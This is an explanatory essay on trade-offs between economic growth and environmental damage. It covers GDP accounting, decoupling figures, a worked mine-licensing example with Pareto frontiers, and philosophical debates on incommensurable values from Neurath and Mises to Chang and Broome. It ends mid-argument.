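# Economic growth against environmental harm: what calculation can and cannot settle

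## GDP, environmental damage, and when the two conflict

Governments often have to choose between an option that brings in more income and one that does less damage to the environment. A ministry may have to decide whether to license a mine, dam a river or route a motorway through a forest, and rules for a whole industry can involve the same choice. Economists have developed methods for combining the income and the damage in a single sum. Philosophers have long argued over how much such a sum can settle, because there may be no single scale that can express the value of both money and a living wetland. The argument also matters for AI systems, since an official could ask one for advice, and better facts and faster calculation may not supply the answer.

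In public debate the income side of the choice usually appears as economic growth, and governments measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP).

### What GDP counts and leaves out

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Final goods and services are those bought by their last user, so flour that a baker turns into bread is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. *Gross Domestic Product*, Callen's primer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes three ways to calculate GDP. Statisticians can add up the value added at each stage of production, which is a producer's sales minus the cost of the inputs it bought. They can add up what final users spend, including what companies spend on machinery. Or they can add up the incomes that production generates: wages, rent,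 interest and profit. Growth is the rise in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes.

GDP includes some things that nobody sells, such as defence and state schooling, but excludes unpaid work at home. Whether it includes natural processes depends on human control. The UN's *Introduction*, a draft of the first chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA, the international rulebook for these statistics), gives the example of a wild forest, whose growth is not production, although felling it is. A country that cuts down such a forest therefore counts the timber as output in GDP without subtracting the loss of the forest.

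Statisticians have made more progress on resource depletion than on GDP's other omissions. When a company mines and sells ore, GDP includes the full value added but deducts nothing for the smaller deposit. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus the wear and tear of machines and buildings. The OECD's *Measuring natural resources* explains that under the 2025 SNA, statisticians also subtract the depletion of natural resources. In *GDP in the Future*, Kroese (2024), the IMF's chief statistician, put the average country's NDP at 10 to 20 per cent below its GDP, and expected the gap to exceed 30 per cent in some mining-dependent economies once depletion counts. Kroese added that faster extraction would then raise the headline growth rate less. The target date for countries to adopt the new rules is 2029–30 (UN Statistics Division, 2025).

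Even the corrected figure excludes environmental assets over which nobody can enforce ownership, such as most of the atmosphere, and doesn't count the services of ecosystems as production, according to the OECD. A company that emits carbon dioxide (CO2) or fills in a wetland doesn't lower GDP or NDP by doing so, unless the loss shows up indirectly, for instance in poorer harvests nearby.

Statisticians count spending to clean up pollution in GDP but do not subtract the pollution itself. eCampusOntario's open textbook *GDP and Welfare* gives the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Steven Landefeld, who then ran the US agency that compiles GDP, defended the practice to Marketplace in *One economic boost we could live without* (2010). He argued that society considers the clean-up worth having, and that nobody can say where such "defensive" spending stops, since even heating a house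 is a defence against the cold. Economists at the French Treasury have described a partial remedy, which is to treat some defensive spending as a cost of production and so remove it from GDP.

How much a clean-up raises GDP depends partly on who pays. If a mining company hires a contractor for 10 million dollars, the contractor's sales rise by 10 million, but the company's value added falls by the same amount because the clean-up counts as an input. If the government hires the same contractor, the payment counts as final spending, and there is no offsetting fall in value added.

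GDP also doesn't measure how income is distributed. A million dollars in profit for one shareholder adds as much to it as a million dollars in wages for forty families. UNCTAD's *Counting what counts* describes a UN expert group's 2026 proposal that countries place 31 other indicators alongside GDP, partly to make such differences visible.

### Output, welfare and net benefit

GDP measures market production, so these omissions are not mistakes in the accounts. The mistake is to read GDP as a measure of welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Simon Kuznets, a founder of national accounting, warned almost a century ago that welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The *Interim Progress Report* (2025) of the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP quotes this warning and adds the example of locks and barbed wire, which have no value in themselves and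 sell best where crime is high.

The relevant quantity for a decision about a particular project is its net benefit, which is everything people gain from it minus everything they give up for it, compared with not going ahead. GDP differs from net benefit even when a project harms nobody. National accountants record exchange value, the price at which a thing changes hands. If a household would have paid 30 dollars for something that costs 20, they record 20 and leave out the household's gain of 10. The OECD also points out that accounts describe what has happened, while an appraisal compares what would happen under each option.

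In an invented example, a company asks a government for a licence to open a mine. The full version of the mine costs 2,000 million dollars to build and runs for 20 years. Each year it adds 500 million dollars to GDP, measured as value added, and brings the country a net gain of 300 million. It emits 1.0 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and building it permanently destroys 1,000 hectares of wetland.

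The net gain is smaller than the addition to GDP because some of the mine's workers and equipment would otherwise have produced something elsewhere. Subtracting that lost production leaves 300 million a year, before accounting for construction costs, the CO2 or the wetland. GDP counts construction as investment, so the 2,000 million spent on building the mine (apart from imported equipment) would raise GDP while the work went on, and a more expensive mine would raise it further. In a calculation of net benefit, the same 2,000 million is a cost. Twenty years at 300 million make 6,000 million, which leaves 4,000 million after construction if a dollar in the last year counts the same as a dollar today.

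The CO2 and the lost wetland are externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that one party creates for another without any payment between them. The mining company compares its sales with its own bills, which don't include the warming or the lost habitat. A government can add such harm to the company's bills with a tax. At *t* dollars per tonne of CO2, the full mine would owe *t* million dollars a year, and the company would go ahead only if the mine still made a profit. Economists call this internalising the externality. The tax is set correctly when it equals the harm a tonne causes, so somebody first has to express that harm in money.

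Some conflicts between growth and the environment exist only in the statistics. Stiglitz (2009), in *GDP Fetishism*, warned that poor measures lead people to see "trade-offs between output and environmental protection that don't exist". Suppose a filter costs a factory 10 million dollars a year and spares its neighbours illness they would pay 50 million to avoid. The factory's recorded value added may fall, but the country is better off by 40 million. The mine is a harder case because its 300 million a year is income people would really have.

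### Whether an economy can grow while its damage falls

Choices like the one about the mine might become rare if whole economies could grow while the damage shrank. Economists call this absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, the damage still grows, but more slowly than GDP. Economists use both terms for emissions, tonnes of material, or any other physical burden.

Emissions equal GDP multiplied by emissions per dollar of GDP. If GDP grows at a yearly rate *g*, emissions fall only when emissions per dollar fall by more than *g*/(1 + *g*). In 2025 world GDP grew by about 3.1 per cent and energy-related CO2 by about 0.4 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in Greentech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025*. CO2 per dollar therefore fell by about 2.6 per cent, short of the 3.0 per cent needed to hold emissions level. The world was in relative decoupling,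 where emissions grow more slowly than GDP, and fairly close to absolute decoupling, where GDP grows without emissions rising.

Total CO2 emissions are projected to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Emissions from land use, mainly peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia, are rising. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The largest part of that decline comes from oil, after the Iran conflict closed the strait of Hormuz. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent.

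Some countries have done better than the world total. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists 40 economies that grew while significantly cutting their fossil CO2 between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. Those 40 economies produce 26 per cent of today's fossil emissions.

A common objection to claims of decoupling is that rich countries have merely moved their factories abroad. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think-tank, addressed this in *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) by examining 113 countries using consumption-based emissions, which assign the CO2 from making a product to the country where it is used. The title of Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* states the main result, which covers 2015 to 2023. That 92 per cent includes relative decoupling. Countries in absolute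 decoupling made up a little over 46 per cent of world GDP, up from 38 per cent in 2006–2015, according to ECIU figures reprinted in HumanProgress' *Global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*.

People who think growth and protection can go together see these trends as evidence that the link is weakening and that policy can break it. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the study behind that estimate, told the Global Carbon Budget that a further acceleration could reverse the rise in emissions within a few years. Growth also pays for the power lines and factories that the change requires, and poor countries need it for reasons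 largely unrelated to the climate. Few people would ask India to stay poor to prevent the 4.4 per cent rise in its fossil emissions expected in 2026.

Post-growth economists accept that absolute decoupling happens but deny that it can happen fast enough while rich economies keep expanding. CSIRO gives the amounts of CO2 that the world can still emit before passing three levels of warming, which can be used to calculate how fast emissions must fall. If annual emissions start at *E* and fall by the same share *r* every year, the total from then on is *E*/*r*. Staying within a budget *B* therefore requires *r* = *E*/*B*, where *E* is 43.3 billion tonnes.

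| Warming limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Yearly fall in emissions needed | Yearly fall in CO2 per dollar needed if GDP grows 3.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 29% | 31% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 8.5% | 11% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 4.2% | 7.1% |

Without any growth, the last column would equal the one before it. The fall in 2025 was about 2.6 per cent, for energy emissions only, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the post-growth side on one point, that growth makes a hard task much harder. Stopping world growth would remove nearly two-thirds of the shortfall between 2.6 and 7.1 per cent for the 2°C limit, but would make little difference for 1.5°C. Most post-growth economists want rich countries to produce less of what does the most harm and to share income and work more evenly, while poor countries keep growing. Because post-growth economists do not propose to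 stop world growth, their policies would remove less of the shortfall.

The calculation assumes that CO2 per dollar would fall as quickly in an economy that had stopped growing, which defenders of growth and post-growth economists dispute. Defenders of growth expect investment in clean technology to dry up along with other investment. They can point to the pandemic, which cut fossil emissions by 5.7 per cent in 2020 before they rose again. A post-growth economist would answer that an unplanned slump is weak evidence about a planned change in which governments protect clean investment. No large economy has tried such a change, so there is little evidence for either view.

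Growth is also easier to decouple from carbon emissions than from material use. A wind farm can replace coal, but it needs steel, copper and land, and post-growth economists expect total material use to keep rising with output even where emissions fall. Extraction still drives growth in some places. The OECD's *Environmentally adjusted multifactor productivity* finds that non-renewable resources contributed on average six times as much to output growth as renewable ones across 49 countries between 1996 and 2018, though a few countries account for much of the difference.

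### Dominated options and the Pareto frontier

A ministry deciding on a licence application cannot wait for this debate to end, and the outcome would not decide the application anyway. The ministry has only a few options. In the invented case there are four, because the company has also drawn up plans for a smaller mine, with two possible sites.

| Option | Cost to build (million dollars) | Added to GDP (million dollars a year) | Net gain (million dollars a year) | CO2 (million tonnes a year) | Wetland destroyed (hectares) |
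|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mine | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Small mine | 1,200 | 300 | 180 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Small mine, badly sited | 1,200 | 300 | 180 | 0.6 | 500 |
| No mine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The badly sited mine costs and earns as much as the other small mine, but it emits more CO2 and destroys more wetland. It is a dominated option, which means that another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The ministry can reject it without deciding how much a hectare of wetland matters. A weight is a number for how much one objective counts against another, and no set of weights above zero makes the badly sited mine the better choice, because moving to the other site saves 0.1 million tonnes of CO2 a year and 200 hectares of wetland without raising costs or reducing earnings.

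The three remaining options form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates. The ministry faces a real trade-off only among these three. Compared with no mine, the small mine brings in 2,400 million dollars over 20 years, after building costs, but emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 and takes up 300 hectares of wetland. Choosing the full mine instead of the small one adds 1,600 million dollars, 10 million tonnes of CO2 and 700 hectares. This expansion brings in less per tonne and per hectare than the small mine does, but someone who cares a great deal about income and little about wetlands should still choose it.

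The options on the frontier depend on the list of objectives. If the ministry cared where the jobs went, and the badly sited mine was next to a town with high unemployment while the better site was not, the badly sited mine would no longer be dominated. Measurement errors could also affect which options are on the frontier, since a better estimate could eliminate a difference of 0.1 million tonnes. A new option could change the frontier too. For example, a full mine that ran on clean electricity, at the same cost and on the same land, would dominate the full mine in the table.

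Technical progress of this kind is decoupling at the scale of one project. It can make more income and less damage possible together, and a country that has been wasteful can gain on both counts just by dropping dominated options. Hard choices can remain even under absolute decoupling, because a country whose emissions fell while its economy grew may still have had an option with less growth and a faster fall in emissions.

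The ranking of the three options on the frontier depends on the weights. If only money and wetland count, and every year is treated alike, the best option is the full mine if a hectare of this wetland is worth less than about $2.3 million, the small mine if it is worth between $2.3 million and $8 million, and no mine if it is worth more. Including the CO2 at any positive price would lower both thresholds.

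## What it means for values to have no common measure

Once a ministry knows what a hectare of the wetland is worth in dollars, it can use the thresholds of $2.3 million and $8 million to pick the best of the three options. Many opponents of such a mine would deny that a hectare is worth any particular number of dollars. They might say that the wetland and the money have no common measure, meaning that no single scale can be used to measure both and add them. People use that phrase for several different claims, some of which are much harder for a ministry to deal with than others.

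### Plural values, missing units and options that nobody can rank

The idea of having no common measure comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers, and they concluded that the two lengths had no shared scale. Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the real numbers put both lengths on one scale, so the Pythagoreans' conclusion was mistaken. Aristotle applied the idea to values. He considered some of them too different for a unit such as money to measure, though he hinted that money might do well enough in practice.

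A value pluralist believes that there are several values and that they do not all reduce to one. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, instead held that everything good was a quantity of pleasure, so a mine's income and a wetland's birds would both matter only through the pleasure they gave. A pluralist thinks the wetland could matter in some further way. This does not imply that values have no common measure, because someone could believe that income and wetlands matter for entirely different reasons and also that a hectare of wetland always counts for exactly as much as 3 million dollars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, pluralism alone does not make options impossible to rank either.

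Two values have a common measure if some cardinal scale covers both. A cardinal scale has units, which show how far apart two things are. A yardstick also has a true zero, so it can show that one stick is twice as long as another. A Fahrenheit thermometer has units but no true zero, so 20°F is ten degrees warmer than 10°F but not twice as hot. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like a list of runners by finishing place with no times. The ministry needs a cardinal scale to subtract the loss of the wetland from the mine's income, because ranks cannot be subtracted.

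We may not need a common measure to find out which option is better. *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, by Chang, gives the example of someone who can spend an annual bonus on a new car or donate it to Oxfam. Perhaps no unit measures both the use of a car and the fulfilment of a moral obligation, but the donation may still be morally better. Similarly, if the full mine destroyed one hectare of common marsh instead of 1,000 hectares of wetland, and emitted nothing, most people would rank it above no mine without having any unit in mind.

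Options are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, whereas "not better than" only rules something out. Incomparable options cannot have a common unit, because a unit would provide a way to compare them. Some philosophers have also assumed the reverse, that options without a common unit cannot be compared, and Chang answers them with her Oxfam example.

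Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" differently. Chang applies it to values that lack a cardinal unit, which is close to the Greek sense. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's usage suits a ministry better, because a ministry chooses between options, and "no common measure" can name the missing unit. Incommensurable options need not be incomparable, since there might be a further positive relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang has proposed one and calls it parity.

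### When one value always wins

Someone who says that nature is beyond price may mean that any amount of nature, however small, is worth more than any amount of income. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation between two values trumping. A person who would not give up a square metre of wetland for any income holds this view. Griffin also described a milder relation, discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. An example is the view of someone who would trade wetland for income until only the country's last few marshes remained, and then stop.

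Griffin listed trumping and discontinuity as forms of incommensurability, but neither makes options hard to rank. If wetland trumps income, the best option is not to build the mine. The ministry could still disagree with that ranking, and trumping is hard to believe when the amounts are extreme. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but who uses some of those four hours to enjoy good meals. Few people think this doctor has misjudged the value of life. Discontinuity is easier to defend, and it may well be what most people mean when they call a habitat irreplaceable.

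Most people are indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that refusing to weigh companionship against money was part of being capable of companionship. But he denied that companionship trumps money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability must be symmetric, and this attitude is not. People who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to keep one, so they do rank friendship far above money.

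Based on Chang's reply, we can ask anyone who says that the wetland and the money cannot be compared whether they would be equally reluctant to see the state spend 4,000 million dollars to save the 1,000 hectares. If they would welcome the spending and reject the mine, they rank the wetland above the money. If they cannot say which side is better for either proposal, the two may be incommensurable.

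### Better in what respect

Chang uses chalk and cheese to show that things can only be compared in some particular respect. The two are a proverbial example of things that can't be compared, but cheese is better in taste. Similarly, one stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but not simply greater. The full mine is better than no mine for national income and worse for the survival of marsh birds. A minister can easily make both judgements, but will find it harder to decide which option is better for the country, all things considered.

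Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared the covering consideration. It has to apply to both things for a comparison to be possible. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than beauty, because tastiness applies to neither. Such cases have no practical importance, because nobody has to choose on that basis. The content of the covering consideration matters much more, because it can change the ranking. Accomplishment may look more important than pleasure in the abstract, but somebody whose idea of a good life is mostly pleasure will rank pleasure higher. Two ministers could both promise to choose whatever is best for the country and then rank the mines differently, because one takes the country to be the people now living in it and the other includes their descendants.

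A government can make options easier to compare by narrowing the criteria. If a law required the ministry to consider only income, the full mine would rank first, provided that a dollar in a later year counted about as much as one today. Lawmakers would then have made the value judgement by deciding that only income counts.

### Neurath's two factories

Economists argued about this a century ago, in a debate over whether a socialist economy could plan production without prices. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath had studied wartime planned economies and wanted a peacetime version that calculated in kind, meaning in tons, hours and dwellings instead of money. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill retell his 1919 example in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (1998). Two factories make the same quantity of the same product. One uses 200 workers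 and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons.

The first factory uses less labour and the second uses less coal, so neither is better on both counts. In a market, prices decide between them. The second factory employs 100 more workers to save 60 tons, so it is cheaper only if a ton of coal costs more than one and two-thirds times what a worker costs over the same period. Neurath argued that a planner who owned both factories on society's behalf could not take the price of coal as given. The value of coal depends on how much later generations will need it, and therefore on whether water power or solar heat will replace it. He wrote in 1928 that somebody who feared "thousands will freeze to death in the future" might choose to use more labour and save coal. The planner would also have to decide how much those future people count.

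Neurath rejected any single unit for comparing plans, including the hours of labour that some Marxists preferred to money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, a supplement to its entry on Neurath, the planner was to describe in statistics how people would live under each plan: what they would eat, how they would be housed, and how often they would fall ill. People would then judge directly between whole plans. If reasons could not settle the choice, Neurath was prepared to toss a coin, which he thought better than relying on bad metaphysics.

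In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) answered that rational production was "completely impossible" without money prices for machines, materials and other means of production. A society could decide without any calculation that it wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine more than 500 of oil. But wine and oil are made through long chains of intermediate goods, and no one could compare all the ways of producing them without prices that showed what each input was worth elsewhere. Friedrich Hayek agreed in 1935, calling Neurath "quite oblivious" of the difficulties of an economy without value calculations.

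Mises accepted that money cannot measure everything, and the same essay uses a waterfall as an example. Someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil, except to the extent that fewer tourists would come. Mises thought it was still rational to take that beauty into account, and that its lack of a price even made the decision easier, because people could judge it directly. He wrote that "judgments of value do not measure" but only put things in order.

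O'Neill has argued in other work that Mises had an algorithmic picture of reason, in which a rational choice is one produced by a mechanical procedure using a single unit of measurement. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, reads Mises differently, and the waterfall passage is good evidence for this reading. On Greenwood's account, Mises wanted prices because economies are complicated, and a decision-maker can use them to calculate what it would cost to keep the waterfall. That cost is the revenue from the waterworks, minus the cost of building and running it, minus the income from tourists who would come only if the waterfall were kept. The decision-maker must then judge whether the waterfall is worth that much. For the full mine, the equivalent figure is 4,000 million dollars, if every year is given equal weight and nobody pays to visit the wetland.

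Mises and Neurath were therefore closer than their quarrel suggests. Mises had the stronger argument about steel, machine parts and most of the other things a mine consumes, and Greenwood finds Neurath's answer to the problem of complexity unsatisfactory, partly because Neurath refused to look for any substitute for prices. Coal is a harder case for Mises' argument. It is an input with a market price, so the price should settle how much of it to burn, but people who are not yet born cannot bid for it. Neurath later retreated to the weaker claim that calculations of profit cannot be the basis of every rational decision, which Mises had already conceded in 1920.

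Martinez-Alier and colleagues take Neurath's side of the debate in their work on ecological economics. They distinguish strong from weak comparability. Under strong comparability, a single comparative term ranks all the available actions, on either a cardinal or an ordinal scale. Under weak comparability, conflicts between values remain, but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgement. They think environmental decisions allow only weak comparability, and they object to energy as a universal unit just as they object to money.

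Part of their case comes from the philosopher Peter Geach's observation that "good" has no definite meaning until it is attached to a noun. A good economist is a person, but not necessarily a good person. So when someone claims that one thing is better than another, we should ask "better what?" A place can be a good habitat and a bad site for a mine, because we judge habitats and mine sites by different standards. This shows that "better" needs a noun, but it is less clear that it rules out a single ranking. The full mine and no mine are both policies, so we can ask which is the better policy.

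The distinction is more persuasive as a description of how people argue. The research project EnvJustice separates disputes within one standard of value from disputes about which standard to use. If villagers sue a mining company over a poisoned well, both sides may accept that money is the right form of redress and argue only about the amount. To keep oil companies out, the U'wa people of Colombia declared that their land was sacred, and a higher offer would not have addressed that claim. An economist can help a good deal with the villagers' dispute, but starting with a price in the U'wa case already takes the company's side on which standard applies.

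### The small improvement argument

So far it has only been possible that some options are incommensurable. The best-known argument that they exist starts from a choice of Raz's, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. The natural conclusion is that they are equally good, and the small improvement argument is meant to block it. The argument has three premises, all with respect to the same covering consideration:

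1. Option A is neither better nor worse than option B.
2. A slightly improved version of A, called A+, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as a stick longer than one of two equal sticks is longer than the other. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. In Raz's example, a slightly better legal career (A+) does not seem better than the life of a clarinettist. In *how to make hard choices*, Chang (2023) imagines a bank adding 500 dollars a month to its offer to someone torn between banking and graphic art. The banking job is now better than it was, but it may still be no better than the job in graphic art.

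Suppose an official studies the full mine and no mine at length, judging each by the good of the country, and finds neither better. The company then finds a saving that raises the mine's total gain over 20 years from 4,000 million dollars to 4,010 million, with the same emissions and loss of wetland. The new plan is plainly better than the old one. If the full mine and no mine had been equally good, the new plan would also be better than no mine. But it would be odd for the official to say that the extra 10 million, a quarter of one per cent, had decided the matter. If it has not, the two original options were not equally good.

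An official who is unmoved by the $10 million saving cannot have an exact price for the wetland. If only money and the wetland mattered, the two options would have been equally good at exactly $4 million a hectare before the saving. The saving raises the break-even price to $4.01 million, so an official who had settled on exactly $4 million would now have to prefer the mine.

A precise price may still exist. Suppose two large jars hold unknown numbers of coins, and neither looks fuller. Adding a coin to one will not convince anybody that it now holds more, even though the jars may have started with exactly the same number. Ignorance can produce the same reactions as incommensurability, so an opponent can accept the official's reactions and still deny the first premise, the third or both. Other philosophers attribute these reactions to the vagueness of the word "better". The argument establishes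 a pattern in people's judgements that any theory of value has to explain, and it makes it unlikely that the options in most hard choices are exactly equal. By itself it does not prove that the mine and the wetland have no true ranking.

### The argument that calculation leaves the choice open

A ministry does not have to resolve that dispute to find that its calculations have run out. The following argument needs only the four premises listed:

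1. No option is best on every objective.
2. A calculation that ranks the options needs weights.
3. Facts and logic do not fix one set of weights.
4. The verdict changes across the weights that remain reasonable.

Therefore facts and logic do not settle the choice.

For the mine, the premise that no option is best on every objective is true, since three options remain on the Pareto frontier. The need for weights is easiest to see in the sum itself. Let *M* be an option's total gain in millions of dollars, *H* the hectares it destroys and *C* its emissions in millions of tonnes of CO2. A calculation that puts these on one scale has the form

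value = *M* − *wH* − *pC*

where *w* is the weight of a hectare in millions of dollars and *p* the weight of a tonne in dollars. The full mine scores 4,000 − 1,000*w* − 20*p*, the small mine 2,400 − 300*w* − 10*p*, and no mine scores zero. Until somebody supplies *w* and *p*, these expressions have no order. Some methods appear to avoid weights, for instance by counting the objectives on which each option wins, but counting them gives every objective the same say. Neurath's direct judgement between whole plans does avoid weights, at the price of no longer being a calculation.

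Most of the controversy is about the premise that facts and logic do not fix the weights. An ecologist can count the species on the 1,000 hectares and predict how many will die out, but cannot derive *w* from those numbers. Economists can use a survey to find out what people would pay to keep a hectare, and an economist may argue that this makes *w* a fact after all. But it is a value judgement that these payments should determine the weight, with a rich person's dollar counting as much as a poor person's. A moral realist, who believes that there are truths about value, may think that one weight is correct whatever anyone would pay. The premise is compatible with this, as long as we cannot find that weight by measurement and logic alone.

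Calling a weight "reasonable" also involves a judgement. The ministry can reject a weight on factual grounds if it rests on a mistake, such as the belief that the wetland will grow back, or on logical grounds if an official applies it inconsistently. But someone could understand everything about the wetland and consistently give it a weight of zero because they do not care about it at all. To exclude that weight, the ministry has to say that such indifference is wrong, which is a judgement about values even if almost everyone might agree with it.

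Whether the verdict changes depends on the case. The results below cover different ranges of reasonable weights, with CO2 left out and every year counted equally.

| Reasonable values for a hectare | Options that come out best somewhere in the range |
|---|---|
| $0.5 million to $2 million | Full mine |
| $3 million to $7 million | Small mine |
| $1 million to $5 million | Full mine, small mine |
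| $1 million to $10 million | Full mine, small mine, no mine |

If everyone's weight lies between $3 million and $7 million, people can disagree by more than a factor of two about what a hectare is worth and still all have to choose the small mine. The argument then fails because its last premise is false. It also fails if all the reasonable weights are below $2.3 million or all are above $8 million. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to show that the range of reasonable weights includes a threshold in the particular case, not just that people disagree about nature.

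The argument does not depend on incommensurable options either, since it would hold even if every pair of options had a true ranking that facts and logic could not reveal. If some options are incommensurable, the problem is harder, because even a perfect judge of values might find no single best option.

People can still give reasons for weights, as Neurath did when he imagined later generations without coal, and some of those reasons are better than others. The economist Amartya Sen also distinguished two standards for justifying a choice. Under optimisation, an option must be at least as good as every alternative, so a choice between incommensurable options could never be justified. Under what Sen called maximisation, an option only has to be no worse than any alternative. If the full mine, the small mine and no mine were all incommensurable with one another, maximisation would let a ministry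 justify choosing any of them, but not the badly sited mine. Chang accepts this where the options are on a par, but holds that no choice between truly incomparable options can be justified.

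## Four explanations of why some comparisons fail

Whether a ministry can justify choosing either the full mine or no mine depends on why nobody manages to rank them. An official's judgment may stay the same when the company's saving raises the gain from $4,000 million to $4,010 million. The official may not know the true ranking, the word "better" may be too vague to settle it, the options may be on a par, or they may be incomparable. Each explanation leads to different advice about what the official should do next. The advice differs even in the simplest version of the calculation, which ignores CO2, counts every year equally and has the two options break even at $4 million a hectare.

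### A ranking that nobody knows

Epistemicists believe that every pair of options has a true ranking, and that a choice feels hard when we can't find out what it is. If a hectare is really worth $4.3 million, for example, not building the mine would be better than both the company's old plan and its new one, and the official would have failed to see it, as with the two jars of coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for this view.

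One advantage of epistemicism is its simplicity. Suppose the mine's gain rises from zero to 20,000 million dollars while the damage stays the same. At the start the mine is clearly worse than no mine, and at the end most people would call it clearly better. An epistemicist needs only one switching point, where the two are equally good. Anyone who believes in a middle zone where neither is better needs two, one where the mine stops being worse and one where it becomes better. They also have to explain why those points fall where they do.

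Donald Regan argued in 1997 that practical reason requires everything to be comparable, but only for the sense of "good" that the philosopher G. E. Moore used. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) defends a more general claim about all comparative words. They argue, for example, that if two things can both be more or less good, then one of them is at least as good as the other. Part of their evidence is that almost everyone who is told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's infers that Kyle's is better. That inference would be a mistake if two papers could be incomparable.

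Their other main argument starts from a rule that sounds obvious, that a good career is better than one that isn't good. A long series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 a year more than the one before, could start with a career that isn't good and end with one that is. Somewhere in the series, a good career comes directly after one that isn't good. People who accept the small improvement argument should expect some legal career to be incomparable with both. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

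A defender of incomparability can reply that the rule fails close to the border between good and not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments that depend on this rule and maintains that incomparability is possible. Dorr and colleagues think it is too easy to dismiss such a deep habit of speech as an error. They are right that their opponents need to explain the error, but people learned to use "good" and "better" mostly on easy cases, and a sound rule of thumb would be most likely to fail on a case like a difference of $10 a year at the very edge of "good".

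Chang's main objection to epistemicism is that in some comparisons there is nothing to be ignorant of. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang imagines someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. A dollop of cream makes the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. The question is only which dessert tastes better to this person now, so they can't have missed a hidden fact. An epistemicist can answer that people misjudge even their own pleasures by a small margin. Chang replies by adding more cream, until the improvement is larger than that margin.

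Nobody has that kind of authority over what is good for a country. For such cases, *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang 2012) appeals to practical certainty, which means being sure enough for the decision at hand. A commuter, for example, can be sure enough that the kitchen lights are off without going back to check. Chang argues that we can be equally sure that neither of two options is better, and that if the true ranking were always out of reach, we might as well toss a coin. But even then, deliberation is worth the trouble if it narrows the range. An official who can't find the exact value of a hectare can still rule out $100 and $1 billion.

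If epistemicism is true, the ministry should gather evidence. An ecologist might discover that the marsh birds would nest elsewhere, which could settle the matter. But the official might learn every such fact and still not know which option is better, because the remaining ignorance would be about value itself, which epistemicists have no way to measure.

### A word without exact boundaries

A man with thin hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Counting the hairs won't help, because "bald" has no exact boundary. John Broome and several other philosophers think that "better" is vague in the same way. Suppose "better for the country" is loose enough to allow any value from $3 million to $5 million a hectare. The full mine is better than no mine on some ways of making the phrase exact and worse on others, so it is indeterminate which is better. Because every exact version still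 ranks the two, defenders of this view can say that one of the three ordinary relations holds, although it is indeterminate which.

The official's reactions fit this explanation well. Espinoza argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that this argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. When the official says that neither option is better, this may mean only that neither is definitely better. Dorr and colleagues compare this remark to saying that someone is "not bald, but also not not bald", which few people intend as a contradiction. They also point out that philosophers often hedge when describing incomparable options. Derek Parfit, for example, wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains is worse. We would expect such hedging if "better" were vague.

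Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incommensurable options. His argument relies on what he called the collapsing principle. As Dorr and colleagues word it, if B is not better than A, and it is not definitely false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

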